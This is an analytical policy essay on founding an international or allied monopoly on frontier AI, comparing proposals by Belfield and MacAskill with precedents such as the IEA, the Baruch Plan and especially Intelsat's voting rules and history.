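|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Second World War | Oil embargo, October 1973 | Reactor accident, 26 April 1986 | Financial crisis, September 2008 | Nuclear arms race | Covid-19, 2020 |
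| First official proposal | October 1943 | 12 December 1973 | 5 May 1986 | 15 November 2008 | 8 December 1953 | November 2020 |
| Agreed text | 25 June 1945 | 18 November 1974 | 26 September 1986 | 2 April 2009 (summit declaration) | October 1956 | 20 May 2025, without annex |
| Proposal to text | 20 months | 11 months | Under 5 months | Under 5 months | 34 months | 54 months |
| Entry into force | 24 October 1945 | 19 January 1976 (provisionally from signing) | 27 October 1986 (reporting); 26 February 1987 (assistance) | No treaty | July 1957 | Not yet |
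| First real operation | General Assembly, January 1946 | Board meeting, 18 November 1974; oil release, January 1991 | Reporting duty, from 27 October 1986 | First meeting, June 2009 | First conference, October 1957; inspection rules, 1961 | None |
| Founders | 51 | 16 | 62 countries drafted; 3 could start the reporting treaty | 24 countries and territories, plus the European Commission | 81 approved the statute; 18 had to ratify | Most of the world negotiated; 60 must ratify |
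| Powers | Binding sanctions and military action, subject to five vetoes | Compulsory oil reserves; sharing in a shortage | Duty to report; assistance optional | Reviews and recommendations | Inspection of civilian nuclear projects | Would share pathogens and the resulting products |
| Main source | United Nations | IEA | IAEA | G20 declarations | The agency's statute | WHO |

### What made some of them quick

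Every quick founding started from an earlier text or body, which seems to make speed possible but not guarantee it. The energy agency's founders could learn from the OECD's failed sharing scheme, and in the summer before the embargo officials had been discussing how to extend that scheme to the United States and Canada. The pandemic negotiations were slow even though they also had predecessors, including the WHO's binding health regulations and a 2011 framework for exchanging influenza samples for vaccines.

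Forethought has published a proposal for the United States to pause frontier AI development for one month when AI crosses certain thresholds, and to call other countries together to draft treaties. After the Chernobyl accident, experts drafted two treaties in less than a month. But those treaties were short and undemanding, the guidelines already existed, and the experts had two months' notice. A founding treaty for an AI monopoly would have to settle who owns the system, who controls it and what happens to existing companies. A month might be enough if governments had agreed on most of that beforehand, as the great powers had before the San Francisco conference.

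The number of countries that have to consent before a body can start work probably affects its speed more than the number of founders. Sixteen countries founded the energy agency in 11 months, but 62 took part in the much faster Chernobyl drafting, while the IAEA's statute began with a group of eight and took years. The reporting convention needed the consent of only three countries, and the energy treaty needed six, provided they held 60 per cent of the votes. An AI monopoly could copy these low thresholds, but it would gain little by starting without the United States or China. The UN's rule, which required ratification by five named countries, would suit it better, but would let any country so named stop the project.

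Weak powers clearly made agreement faster after Chernobyl. Within months, states working through the International Atomic Energy Agency had agreed to report nuclear accidents, but a treaty on reactor safety took the same agency eight years. However, the Pandemic Agreement has been very slow despite its weak powers, and the International Energy Agency quickly got fairly strong ones. Its members all feared oil shortages, and each promised to share its oil in an emergency in return for a claim on everyone else's. The UN's powers look stronger still, but the great powers that wrote the Charter could veto any use of them against themselves.

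Governments seem willing to create a strong body quickly if the countries whose consent it needs expect to gain from it or can exempt themselves. A monopoly on frontier AI could not exempt the United States, because most of the developers it would have to absorb are American. The American government would therefore need to expect a substantial gain.

Legal shortcuts mostly save time after negotiations end, but that stage can take up much of the total time. The energy treaty was signed 11 months after Kissinger's speech and came into force 14 months after that. When there is no crisis pushing parliaments to act quickly, the wait after signing can be much longer. The United States signed trade agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea in 2006 and 2007, but none took effect until 2012.

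Provisional application could remove some of that delay for an AI monopoly by letting a governing board meet, hire staff and collect money from the day of signing. It could not speed up the ban on rival projects if the AI treaty, like the energy treaty, provisionally bound governments only as far as their existing laws allowed. Most countries have no law that forbids companies from training frontier models, so their parliaments would have to pass one first.

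### Giving up an industry or a weapon

The energy agency came closest to interfering with an industry, but its treaty binds governments. Oil companies kept their owners and advised the agency on how to share supplies. The UN Charter requires members to make armed forces available when the Security Council asks, but the committee meant to direct those forces was effectively defunct by 1948, as van der Merwe and Hadshar point out. Eisenhower's nuclear bank also failed to work as planned. Pandemic negotiators have not finished the part that would affect what drug companies do with their products. The European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952, and Intelsat, founded in 1964, pooled more than any of these bodies, but neither was a hurried response to a sudden emergency.

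A list of the bodies that governments managed to found also makes success look more likely and quicker than it is, because it leaves out the crises after which they tried and failed. The most relevant failure is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima. An international authority would have owned or managed the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, and eventually no country would have had its own nuclear weapons. The plan had failed by the end of December because the Soviet Union opposed it.

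The plan had several of the advantages that helped other bodies form quickly. American officials had already written a detailed report to base it on, the UN provided a forum, and very few countries could block it. It also resembles an AI monopoly more closely than anything in the table does. But neither its failure, a single case from the start of the Cold War, nor the speed of the Chernobyl conventions is enough to establish whether a similar plan would succeed.

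## Could an alliance of democracies start one and admit rivals later?

The Baruch Plan could not begin until the United States and the Soviet Union both agreed to it. An alliance of democracies would postpone the need for a rival's agreement by building the leading AI project first and dealing with China afterwards.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a general case for admitting members in stages. In their model, countries want different amounts of cooperation, and an organisation that starts with the keenest and admits the others gradually often ends up with deeper commitments than one that admits everybody at the start. The keenest countries can set demanding terms because they don't have to satisfy lukewarm members, and latecomers must then accept those terms or stay out.

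Suppose five countries would ideally put 100, 90, 60, 30 and 20 per cent of their advanced chips into a common project. If all five start it together and decide by majority, they settle on 60, because three of them would vote against anything higher and three against anything lower. If only the first three start it, they settle on 90. The other two may still join later if staying out has become worse for them than contributing 90 per cent of their chips. Three of the five members would then prefer to lower the share to 60, and under majority rule they could. A two-thirds rule would stop them. So starting with a small group secures deep commitments only if the founders also make those commitments hard to reverse by vote.

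World trade offers a precedent. In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. China applied to join in 1986 and entered the agreement's successor, the World Trade Organization, in 2001, on terms stricter in several respects than those for existing members. This is roughly what the theory predicts, but admission took 15 years. In January 2018, the US Trade Representative told Congress that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry on those terms. The best Chinese AI models are months behind the American ones, so an AI alliance could not count on having anywhere near 15 years.

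### A partnership that grows by stages

Belfield proposes that the United States lead a partnership with allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and with the main chip and AI companies. His model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid part of the cost. Partners that paid more got more of the technology and got it earlier. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget. The partnership would develop in five phases.

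1. Governments agree on a pilot project, its funding, its private partners and its site. Other customers will already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the governments promise to buy the next one.
2. The partnership builds a computing cluster and trains a frontier model, with thorough risk assessments and enough security to resist state spies. Members use the model over the internet, or licensed firms in each country hold copies of the weights.
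3. If the pilot goes well, the members buy the following generation of chips and train again. Belfield expects a decision like this every one to two years, so no government has to commit the whole sum at the start.
4. The remaining private and national projects join.
5. The partnership reaches agreements with adversaries.

The monopoly forms in the fourth phase, without a ban. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Once the partnership moved on to a newer generation, it could sell its old chips to licensed companies. A company that stayed out could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's models.

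American law already provides a basis for part of this. The Defense Production Act, as Belfield describes it, mainly lets the government require companies to fill its orders before anyone else's. Getting Nvidia to refuse all its other customers would probably take new legislation or a very generous contract. Allocating new chips would also do little about the chips that companies already own, so the monopoly would become real only as those chips fell behind newer ones.

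Belfield ranks the allied partnership against a private project and a project run by one government. The ranking is his own judgment, and he says specialists in AI governance have reached no consensus.

| Quality | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
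| Hard to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Secure against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

Belfield uses "legitimate" to mean that people widely accept the process as fair and that it spreads the benefits broadly. The allied project ranks first on five qualities and last on feasibility. But the ranks don't measure the gap between first and last place, and the project would have none of the other six qualities if it never started.

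Several of the high rankings also assume that allies can restrain the United States, but Belfield's partnership gives them little power to do so. He expects Washington to make the decisions and consult the others, because it would not want to be outvoted or stuck. The computing clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American agencies. An ally that objected could complain, or leave and stop supplying equipment, but the trained models would stay in the United States. In the F-35 programme, the United States removed Turkey, which had paid in and made parts for the aircraft, after Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system in 2019.

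Belfield's better argument is that allies make secrecy difficult. American officials hid the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress and even from the vice-president. Several parliaments would have to debate an allied project, and companies and governments would want evidence before they paid for the next stage. This scrutiny could discourage a reckless decision even if no ally had a vote on it.

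### "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's design, written for Forethought, does give the allies votes. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that governments created in 1964 to own a global satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) offers Intelsat as an alternative to the usual comparisons with CERN and the Manhattan Project.

MacAskill proposes nine founders. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, have companies that the chip industry needs. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out so that China could join more easily. Taiwan could join later under the name Chinese Taipei.

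MacAskill imagines advocates inside the United States persuading Washington to open talks while the other democracies form a coalition so they can bargain as a group. Once the coalition and the United States reach a deal, these founders invite everyone else.

Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice what Grok 4 took in 2025, without the project's approval. The project could change the threshold, and it could approve a large outside run as long as inspectors could verify that the developer was not giving the model a meaningful ability to automate AI research. The monopoly would therefore restrict that ability, the one MacAskill most fears, more tightly than others. The project's contractors would carry out training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they otherwise would.

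The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission or attack members. Half of that would be divided equally among these countries and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale in stages to other governments and to companies. The draft treaty invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members, and shares held by companies would carry no votes.

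Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. If the reserved tenth raised no money, a $1 trillion training run would cost the United States about $580 billion and the other eight founders about $170 billion. The buyers of the last 23 per cent would pay the remaining $250 billion, roughly. MacAskill lists cost-sharing first among the attractions for Washington, but the United States would still pay more than half.

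### Whom the United States would have to persuade

Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, in MacAskill's proposal, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the system, setting limits on the system's values, deploying a model, releasing weights and amending the treaty.

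Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model that some of its allies think is unsafe. Whether the United States has two-thirds of the votes depends on who has bought the shares for sale, because votes follow equity but companies cannot vote. MacAskill does not make entirely clear whether the tenth of the equity reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. He lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that these shares do not, but he also gives the American share of the votes as 52 per cent, which is correct only if every share carries a vote.

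| Which shares carry votes | Total votes | US share | Further votes the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 78% | None |
| Founders' shares, plus all 23 points sold to countries | 90 | 58% | 8 |
| Every share, including the reserved tenth | 100 | 52% | About 15 |

The United States would start with more than two-thirds of the votes by itself. It would keep that majority until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points for sale, which might never happen if companies bought most of those shares. In the last row, by contrast, it would need all eight of the other founders or some of the newer shareholders to reach two-thirds.

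The requirement that six of the nine founders agree is a much firmer check on the United States. Even with all four of its Five Eyes partners it would be one founder short, so to deploy the model it would also need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Those four countries, which have the most leverage over the chip supply, would therefore have a joint veto, although New Zealand's consent would count for as much as Japan's.

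However, the draft treaty that MacAskill attaches to his proposal omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This would allow the United States to make every major decision alone in the early years, including amending the treaty. The omission may be an oversight in what MacAskill calls work in progress, but allied negotiators would need to notice it. In either version, the United States could block any major decision, because the others would never hold more than 48 per cent of the shares.

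### Drawing in the countries outside

The economist William Nordhaus explained in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that a small group can attract outsiders if its members get something they can deny to everyone else. A country gains from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not it makes any itself, so in Nordhaus's model only weak climate agreements held together voluntarily. But when members put even a small tariff on imports from non-members, a large group joined and made substantial cuts.

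A club can exclude outsiders from AI more easily than from clean air, because suppliers can refuse to sell chips or access to models. MacAskill's project would offer outsiders benefits at two levels. Full members would get votes, a share of the profits and the right to buy frontier chips. Other countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to models, trade in AI products, part of the reserved equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

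Most countries have no frontier project to give up, so they would sacrifice almost nothing to be in good standing. If about 190 countries divided the equal half of the reserved equity, each would hold roughly 0.026 per cent. In a project worth $10 trillion, that would be about $2.6 billion, a large sum for a small island state.

A country that could build frontier AI itself would be harder to persuade to join. Nordhaus's tariffs cost the members little and even bring in revenue, but a chip embargo deprives the members' companies of customers. It also gives the excluded country a strong reason to make its own chips, and once it does, the embargo stops working. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so threatening to cut China off would add less pressure than it seems to. The alliance would probably have to offer to lift existing restrictions as well as threaten new ones.

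Cheap access to the alliance's models is also worth much less to a government that can download a slightly less advanced Chinese model for free, with no conditions attached. The alliance's benefits would become more attractive if it pulled well ahead, or if China stopped publishing its models' weights.

### Would China join?

Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable. Members would have access to a strategically important technology, so letting in an adversary would create too great a risk of espionage and theft. In his fifth phase, the partnership would therefore offer China inspections instead of membership. It might show China the size of clusters, the timing of training runs and redacted risk assessments. Because investment would rise in visible steps, China could also be more confident that no member was hiding a second project of the same size.

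MacAskill would invite China to buy shares and join, but not as a founder, because he presumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as one. His draft treaty makes it a major decision to turn away an applicant that is willing to invest and obey the rules, so such an applicant can join unless two-thirds vote to reject it. If the rule about founders applied, the United States could not keep China out by itself.

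Belfield and MacAskill disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by joining. In Belfield's partnership, members may receive copies of the model. In MacAskill's, later members get money, votes and chips, but only the founders hold the model weights, which are split among them. China could join MacAskill's version without getting the weights, which partly addresses Belfield's worry about theft, though Chinese officials would still learn a good deal from sitting on the board.

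The offer might not interest China, however. Even if it bought all 23 points for sale, it would have about a quarter of the votes, too few to block a major decision. It would need permission to train frontier models and would have to rely on a project in which its main rival held a majority. China would have little reason to accept if it expected to catch up, though it might accept if it had fallen hopelessly behind and had no better choice. MacAskill thinks his project is less likely to include China than one led by the UN, and he counts this as a disadvantage.

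Without China, neither plan produces a worldwide monopoly unless chip controls keep Chinese developers well behind. Belfield wrote in 2024 that those controls were keeping China from competing at the cutting edge. Two years later Chinese developers were still only months behind, a gap that might allow the alliance a short pause at a dangerous moment but not a long one. The alliance would have merged its own members' projects, but it would still be racing China until China joined or stopped.

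### Provoking a rival bloc

An alliance might make the race worse. China could see a group of hostile governments pooling their resources and denying it chips, and respond by merging its own developers and recruiting allies. Something similar happened in May 1955, when West Germany joined NATO. Within days, the Soviet Union and seven other countries signed the Warsaw Pact. The Soviet Union already dominated most of those countries, though, so the pact mostly formalised an existing bloc.

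Belfield replies that an American project without allies would frighten China more than an alliance would. A country that cannot win the race can submit, negotiate or threaten to escalate, with anything from sanctions and cyberattacks to military strikes. It is most likely to escalate if it fears a surprise attack. One president could plan such an attack in secret, but secrecy would be hard to keep if half a dozen allied governments and several companies were involved. Belfield adds that a clear lead would give the alliance time to be careful.

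This argument is persuasive as a comparison with a national project, but less so as a comparison with private companies, which Belfield also ranks as less peaceful than an alliance. China currently faces several competing American companies, and could easily see their merger under allied governments as mobilisation. A clear lead would let the alliance hurry less, but it would also make China more afraid.

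MacAskill's remedy is to make sure that countries outside the alliance also benefit. The most important benefit is a promise to respect their sovereignty, but it is also the least certain, because nobody could enforce it against a project that had built superintelligence. Outsiders could more easily believe in promises of money and access, because the alliance would provide both while the project was under way.

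### Leaks

More members would also mean more people with access to secrets. The usual example of this risk is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who worked on the Manhattan Project and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. But keeping out foreigners would not have kept the bomb secret. Belfield points out that Fuchs was one of many atomic spies, and several of the others were American.

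Belfield also argues that the United States has already solved a version of this problem. It shares highly sensitive intelligence with the other Five Eyes countries and develops weapons with its allies. An allied project could require the same precautions, such as intrusive background checks, limits on foreign travel and windowless rooms where phones are banned. AI companies are unlikely to impose these voluntarily, because staff would leave for competitors. So an allied project might leak less than today's companies do, even if it leaked more than a purely American one.

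The case is strongest when all the computers are in the United States and only the Five Eyes are involved. MacAskill's founders include four countries outside that group, and half of the project's computing would be outside the United States. Belfield's option of giving licensed firms copies of the weights would create even more places to steal them from. Some of the arrangements that let allies check American power also make theft easier, so the founders would have to decide how much risk of theft to accept for a stronger check on that power.

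A country that shares in the project has less need to steal from it or build its own. The harm from a leak also depends on how far ahead the alliance is, because a rival that stole the weights would gain the months or years by which it was behind.

### What the allies could threaten

The allies' bargaining power comes mainly from chips. They could refuse to supply the United States with chipmaking machines, or threaten to supply China instead. MacAskill writes that governments could also threaten to forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or buy up chips and agree to use them only in an international project. The most extreme threats he mentions are cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

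The usefulness of the chip threat depends on how quickly it would slow the United States. If ASML stopped shipping machines, existing factories would keep making chips with the machines they had, and American companies would keep the chips already in their data centres. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which proposes a partnership without the superpowers, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent. A Dutch embargo might slow the United States in a few years' time, which would be too late if AGI were one year away.

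Taiwan could do damage much sooner by withholding finished chips, but it is not one of MacAskill's founders and depends on American help against a Chinese invasion. South Korea could also act quickly, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. It too relies on American protection. Even the Netherlands is exposed to American pressure, because ASML makes light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego.

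The allies could hurt the United States, but many of them would hurt themselves more. MacAskill reasonably replies that they would not be asking for much. The United States would keep 52 per cent of the equity and control most decisions, and a threat that is only slightly believable may win a small concession. By the same logic, the allies' leverage would probably not win them equal control. Their leverage would also work best early, while the United States still needed several more generations of chips.

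The largest doubt is whether the United States would be willing to take part. Its export-control decision in June affected allies as well as adversaries, cutting Europeans off from two of Anthropic's models, and in September President Trump rejected international schemes to govern AI. Belfield had already ranked the allied project last for feasibility in 2024.

### An alliance without the United States

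If Washington refused, its allies could try to build their own project. Belfield imagines combining Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls this very much a second-best option. The United States could threaten to withdraw military protection from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Belfield doubts that those countries could defend themselves or that Britain and France would protect them instead. He thinks the idea is useful mainly as a threat that might persuade Washington to let its allies in.

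On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland took a small step in this direction by launching the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, as Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announced. The initiative will be a non-profit laboratory with more than €1 billion in initial funding. Private partners, including the German technology company Schwarz Digits and the American chip designer AMD, have promised €800 million over five years. Governments plan to add 100 million hours a year of computing on public AI chips. The laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

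These sums are tiny compared with what the leading companies spend. The *Blueprint* forecast that American companies would spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Chinese companies nearly $100 billion. At that rate, American companies would spend the equivalent of the European laboratory's initial budget in about a day and a half.

The computing time is more substantial, but still small. A hundred million hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. If they were Nvidia H100s working at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶, so the laboratory would need about three and a half years of its whole allowance to repeat that run. Newer chips might cut this to a year and a half, but Belfield projects that a frontier run in 2030 will need tens of millions of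 H100s.

Europe has larger plans for computing. *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, from the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, describes a scheme with a target of more than €30 billion in total investment, spread across up to seven very large data centres. The EU itself would contribute at most €5 billion. Even the full €30 billion is about six weeks of American spending at the 2025 rate.

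The new laboratory is meant for research that the Élysée describes as too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities, rather than for the race to build ever larger language models. The Élysée hopes it will keep talented people in Europe and produce new companies. If the research found a much cheaper way to build advanced AI, the comparison with American spending would matter less. But the laboratory also promises open science, and publishing such a discovery would let everyone else use it, which would undermine a monopoly.

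For now, the laboratory would give Europe little bargaining power with Washington. Its members include the Netherlands and Germany, two of the four chip countries on MacAskill's list of founders. But the other two, Japan and South Korea, have not joined, and without them the Europeans would not have the four founders needed to block a major decision.

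## What does Intelsat show about a leader sharing control with allies?

European governments were in a similarly weak position in 1964, when they joined Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill based his design. Only the United States had launched communications satellites, and no European rocket could put one into orbit. American officials could have built a network alone and rented out the channels, but they chose to share ownership. Less than nine years later, they gave up their majority of the votes.

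MacAskill also co-wrote, with Hadshar, the study that recommends Intelsat as a model for AI. The study is useful but worth checking against the treaties, American government papers from the time, and the work of historians who aren't advocating an AI project.

### Why the United States wanted partners

President Kennedy announced the plan for a global satellite system in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. The United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, so it could win quickly there. Hadshar says American officials also hoped the system would spread American culture and keep poorer countries from turning communist. Slotten, in *Satellite Communications, Organizational Arrangements, and the Global Context of Entrepreneurial Activity*, agrees that Soviet competition was part of the reason Kennedy reversed the previous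 administration's policy. These aims may have been less clear at the time than they look now. Whalen (2014), in *The Rise and Fall of COMSAT*, finds that the government's intentions weren't really clear even after long hearings and debates in Congress.

The other motive was fear of AT&T, the company that carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States. In the summer of 1960 it told regulators that it wanted to build a satellite system. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky, so a system needs many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above one point on the equator, and three can cover most of the world. AT&T's system would probably have served the profitable routes between rich countries, which would have done little to win the United States goodwill in Africa or Asia.

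Government departments disagreed about who should own the system. The Defense Department preferred a private owner because it feared legislation would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that diplomats would handle the talks with foreign governments. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 was a compromise. It created COMSAT, a private company with a legal duty to build a global system with other countries. Telephone companies and other carriers got half the shares, and the public got the rest. The president appointed three of the 15 directors.

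The United States shared control of Intelsat partly because it needed other countries' cooperation. Hadshar is right that no foreign government had pushed it into sharing, but emphasising this makes the decision look more generous than it was. A telephone network is useless without people at the other end, so other countries had to build ground stations, or let Americans build them, and agree to reserve radio frequencies. An American position paper of February 1964, reprinted in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, called European participation desirable if the system was to cover its costs. By contrast, a country with the best AI system could use it at home without asking anyone abroad to install anything. It may need foreign chips, but it can buy them without giving the seller any control over the system.

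### The interim agreements

According to the position paper for a meeting in Rome with 22 European governments, American bargaining power might be "at its peak" in the system's early years, while the United States had a monopoly on the rockets. The paper also predicted the deal. Because the Europeans knew they could not stop the Americans from dominating at first, they would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT run the temporary one.

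COMSAT preferred to negotiate with each country separately, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating together. The United States kept the group small and avoided the UN, where it expected poorer countries to demand one vote each and the Soviet Union to stall. American officials held talks with the Soviets, but a State Department lawyer recommended waiting until June 1964, when the European negotiations would be too far advanced for the Soviets to do much harm. The Soviet delegation objected to basing votes on telephone traffic, which gave the Americans a majority. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence at first.

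The interim agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1964, six months after the Rome meeting, and needed only two countries to take effect. Fifteen countries signed that day, and 11 of them were bound immediately, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

COMSAT ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, before any partner had signed the agreements, which required every member to pay its share of what COMSAT had already spent. Early Bird was launched in April 1965. Members could use inventions from the jointly funded work for free, except those related to rockets.

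### What the allies' votes were worth

Each member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The founders based the quotas on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic. Hadshar points out that they counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which increased the American share. The first phase was expected to cost $200 million, so the United States owed $122 million and the Vatican, the smallest member, $100,000.

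| Prospective members in 1964 | Quota (per cent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

These figures come from the annex to the treaty, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Hadshar puts the initial American share at 60.1 per cent and says that it could never fall below 50.5. The 60.1 is probably a slip for 61.0, which is the figure in the annex and the only one with which the 19 quotas add up to exactly 100. The treaty let newcomers take up to 17 per cent in total and reduced every founder's quota in proportion, so each founder would always keep at least 83 per cent of its original share. An initial share of 60.1 per cent could therefore have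 fallen to 49.9, but one of 61.0 could fall only to 50.6, so Hadshar is right that the United States had a guaranteed majority.

Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast. The United States could win these alone, although it could not hold a meeting unless partners with at least 8.5 votes attended. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the choice of satellites, the budget, large contracts and COMSAT's own fee, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, which at the start meant 73.5 votes. The other countries together had 39, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States.

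Suppose COMSAT wanted a type of satellite that every European member opposed. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan together had 69.5 votes, four too few. They would have needed the support of Britain, France or West Germany, or of a couple of smaller countries such as Italy and Switzerland. But for some decisions about getting the first global system built, if the committee had still not decided after 60 days, the number of votes the United States needed from other members fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5. If all three sided with the United States, a united Europe could delay such a decision for two months but could not stop it. On other matters, such as the price of a channel, there was no deadline, so Europe could block a decision indefinitely.

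Even this protection depended on Intelsat staying small. The 12.5 votes were a fixed number that newcomers could help supply. Once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, the United States could have overruled every European member by winning over all the newcomers, Canada, Australia and Japan. Allies who accept a minority share in an AI project would have to watch for this too, since a leader can recruit new members who vote with it. In practice, according to Hadshar, Intelsat's committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

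Europeans had their own reasons for accepting weighted voting. Slotten (2015) notes in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* that Britain took the International Monetary Fund as its model, and that Western Europe gained more from weighted votes than most of the world did. With one vote per country, poorer countries would eventually have outnumbered the Europeans as well as the Americans.

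### How the United States lost its majority

The interim agreements required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and then a conference, with the aim of having a new treaty in force a year later. They set few requirements for the treaty, which had to protect members' investments, stay open to any country in the International Telecommunication Union and give every member some say in general policy. They did not require the United States to accept a smaller share, and if the talks failed, the interim terms would continue.

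The United States could therefore have refused to give anything up. In October 1967 it offered to limit itself to half the votes. Important decisions would need a two-thirds majority, and COMSAT would stay on as manager, at least at first. These terms would have preserved the US veto. The Europeans replied a year later that no group of two or three large members should be able to force through or block a decision.

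In *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of internal papers from October and November 1968, American officials concluded that they could not get a permanent veto because the Europeans and probably others would object too strongly. One idea was to give up the veto in exchange for a promise that COMSAT would remain manager for some years. The officials also recommended giving each country one vote at the conference, because proposing weighted voting would look like proof that the United States meant to dominate. Intelsat had 63 members by then, and the Americans did not want outsiders to see it as an exclusive club under their control. The motive that first led the United States to share the system now made it hard to refuse to share more.

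The conference opened in February 1969 and took three sessions over more than two years to agree on a text. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that broke the deadlock. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) came into force on 12 February 1973, three years late. It based votes on each member's actual use of the system and capped any member's share at 40 per cent. If a member's use entitled it to more, the other governors on the board divided the excess equally.

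A decision now needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of votes. On a board of 20, any 17 could outvote the United States. To block a decision, the United States needed three other governors on its side and more than a third of the votes. The papers of 1968 had described a rule requiring two other governors as fairly harmless, because the United States could almost certainly find two. The Europeans got what they had asked for, since no three members could pass or block anything alone.

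COMSAT lost management of the system after a transition that ended in 1979, and a director general who answered to the board took over. The treaty also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, but the board kept control of building and running the satellites. This suited the Americans, whose papers had recommended giving the assembly anything that would "enhance its prestige and sense of reality" except control over basic decisions.

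In Intelsat, the leading country promised to renegotiate and kept its promise, making large concessions. But by then the United States already had most of what it wanted. The system was geostationary, as the American government had wished, and had reached global coverage in 1969, when 500 million people watched the Moon landing, according to GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress. Cochetti (2024), writing for a website of former COMSAT staff, judges that the plan basically worked and made the United States look like the generous superpower. But he also credits the Peace Corps and other programmes, and nobody can tell how much of the goodwill came from satellites.

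### A monopoly of little more than a decade

Intelsat was never a monopoly by law. The interim agreement's preamble expresses a desire for "a single global commercial communications satellite system", but none of its 15 articles forbids members from building another. Hadshar writes that the interim agreements disallowed regional systems, which fairly describes the policy but goes further than the text.

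The American monopoly on rockets that could launch communications satellites was the main barrier to Western competitors. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967), a White House directive, allowed officials to refuse satellite technology and launches to countries that would use them in ways inconsistent with the single system. When France and West Germany built a satellite called Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. European governments responded by developing their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. An embargo on AI chips carries the same risk that the embargoed countries will develop their own, as American allies did with rockets.

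The Soviet Union and its partners signed an agreement for a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. The agreement refers to sovereignty and equality, in contrast to Intelsat's system of votes based on telephone traffic. Intersputnik stayed small, partly because most of the Soviet Union's long-distance communication was domestic. Intelsat could tolerate this rival because it had little interest in Intelsat's market, but a monopoly on frontier AI could not tolerate even a small competitor capable of building a dangerous system.

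More serious competition came from Intelsat's own members. Under the permanent treaty, they were to consult the assembly before setting up separate international systems, but the assembly's findings were only recommendations. Members built domestic systems in the 1970s and regional ones, such as Eutelsat in Europe and Arabsat in the Middle East, in the 1980s. The United States, which had founded the monopoly, also helped to end it. In 1984 President Reagan declared that separate international systems were in America's national interest, and four years later PanAmSat, a private American company, launched its first satellite.

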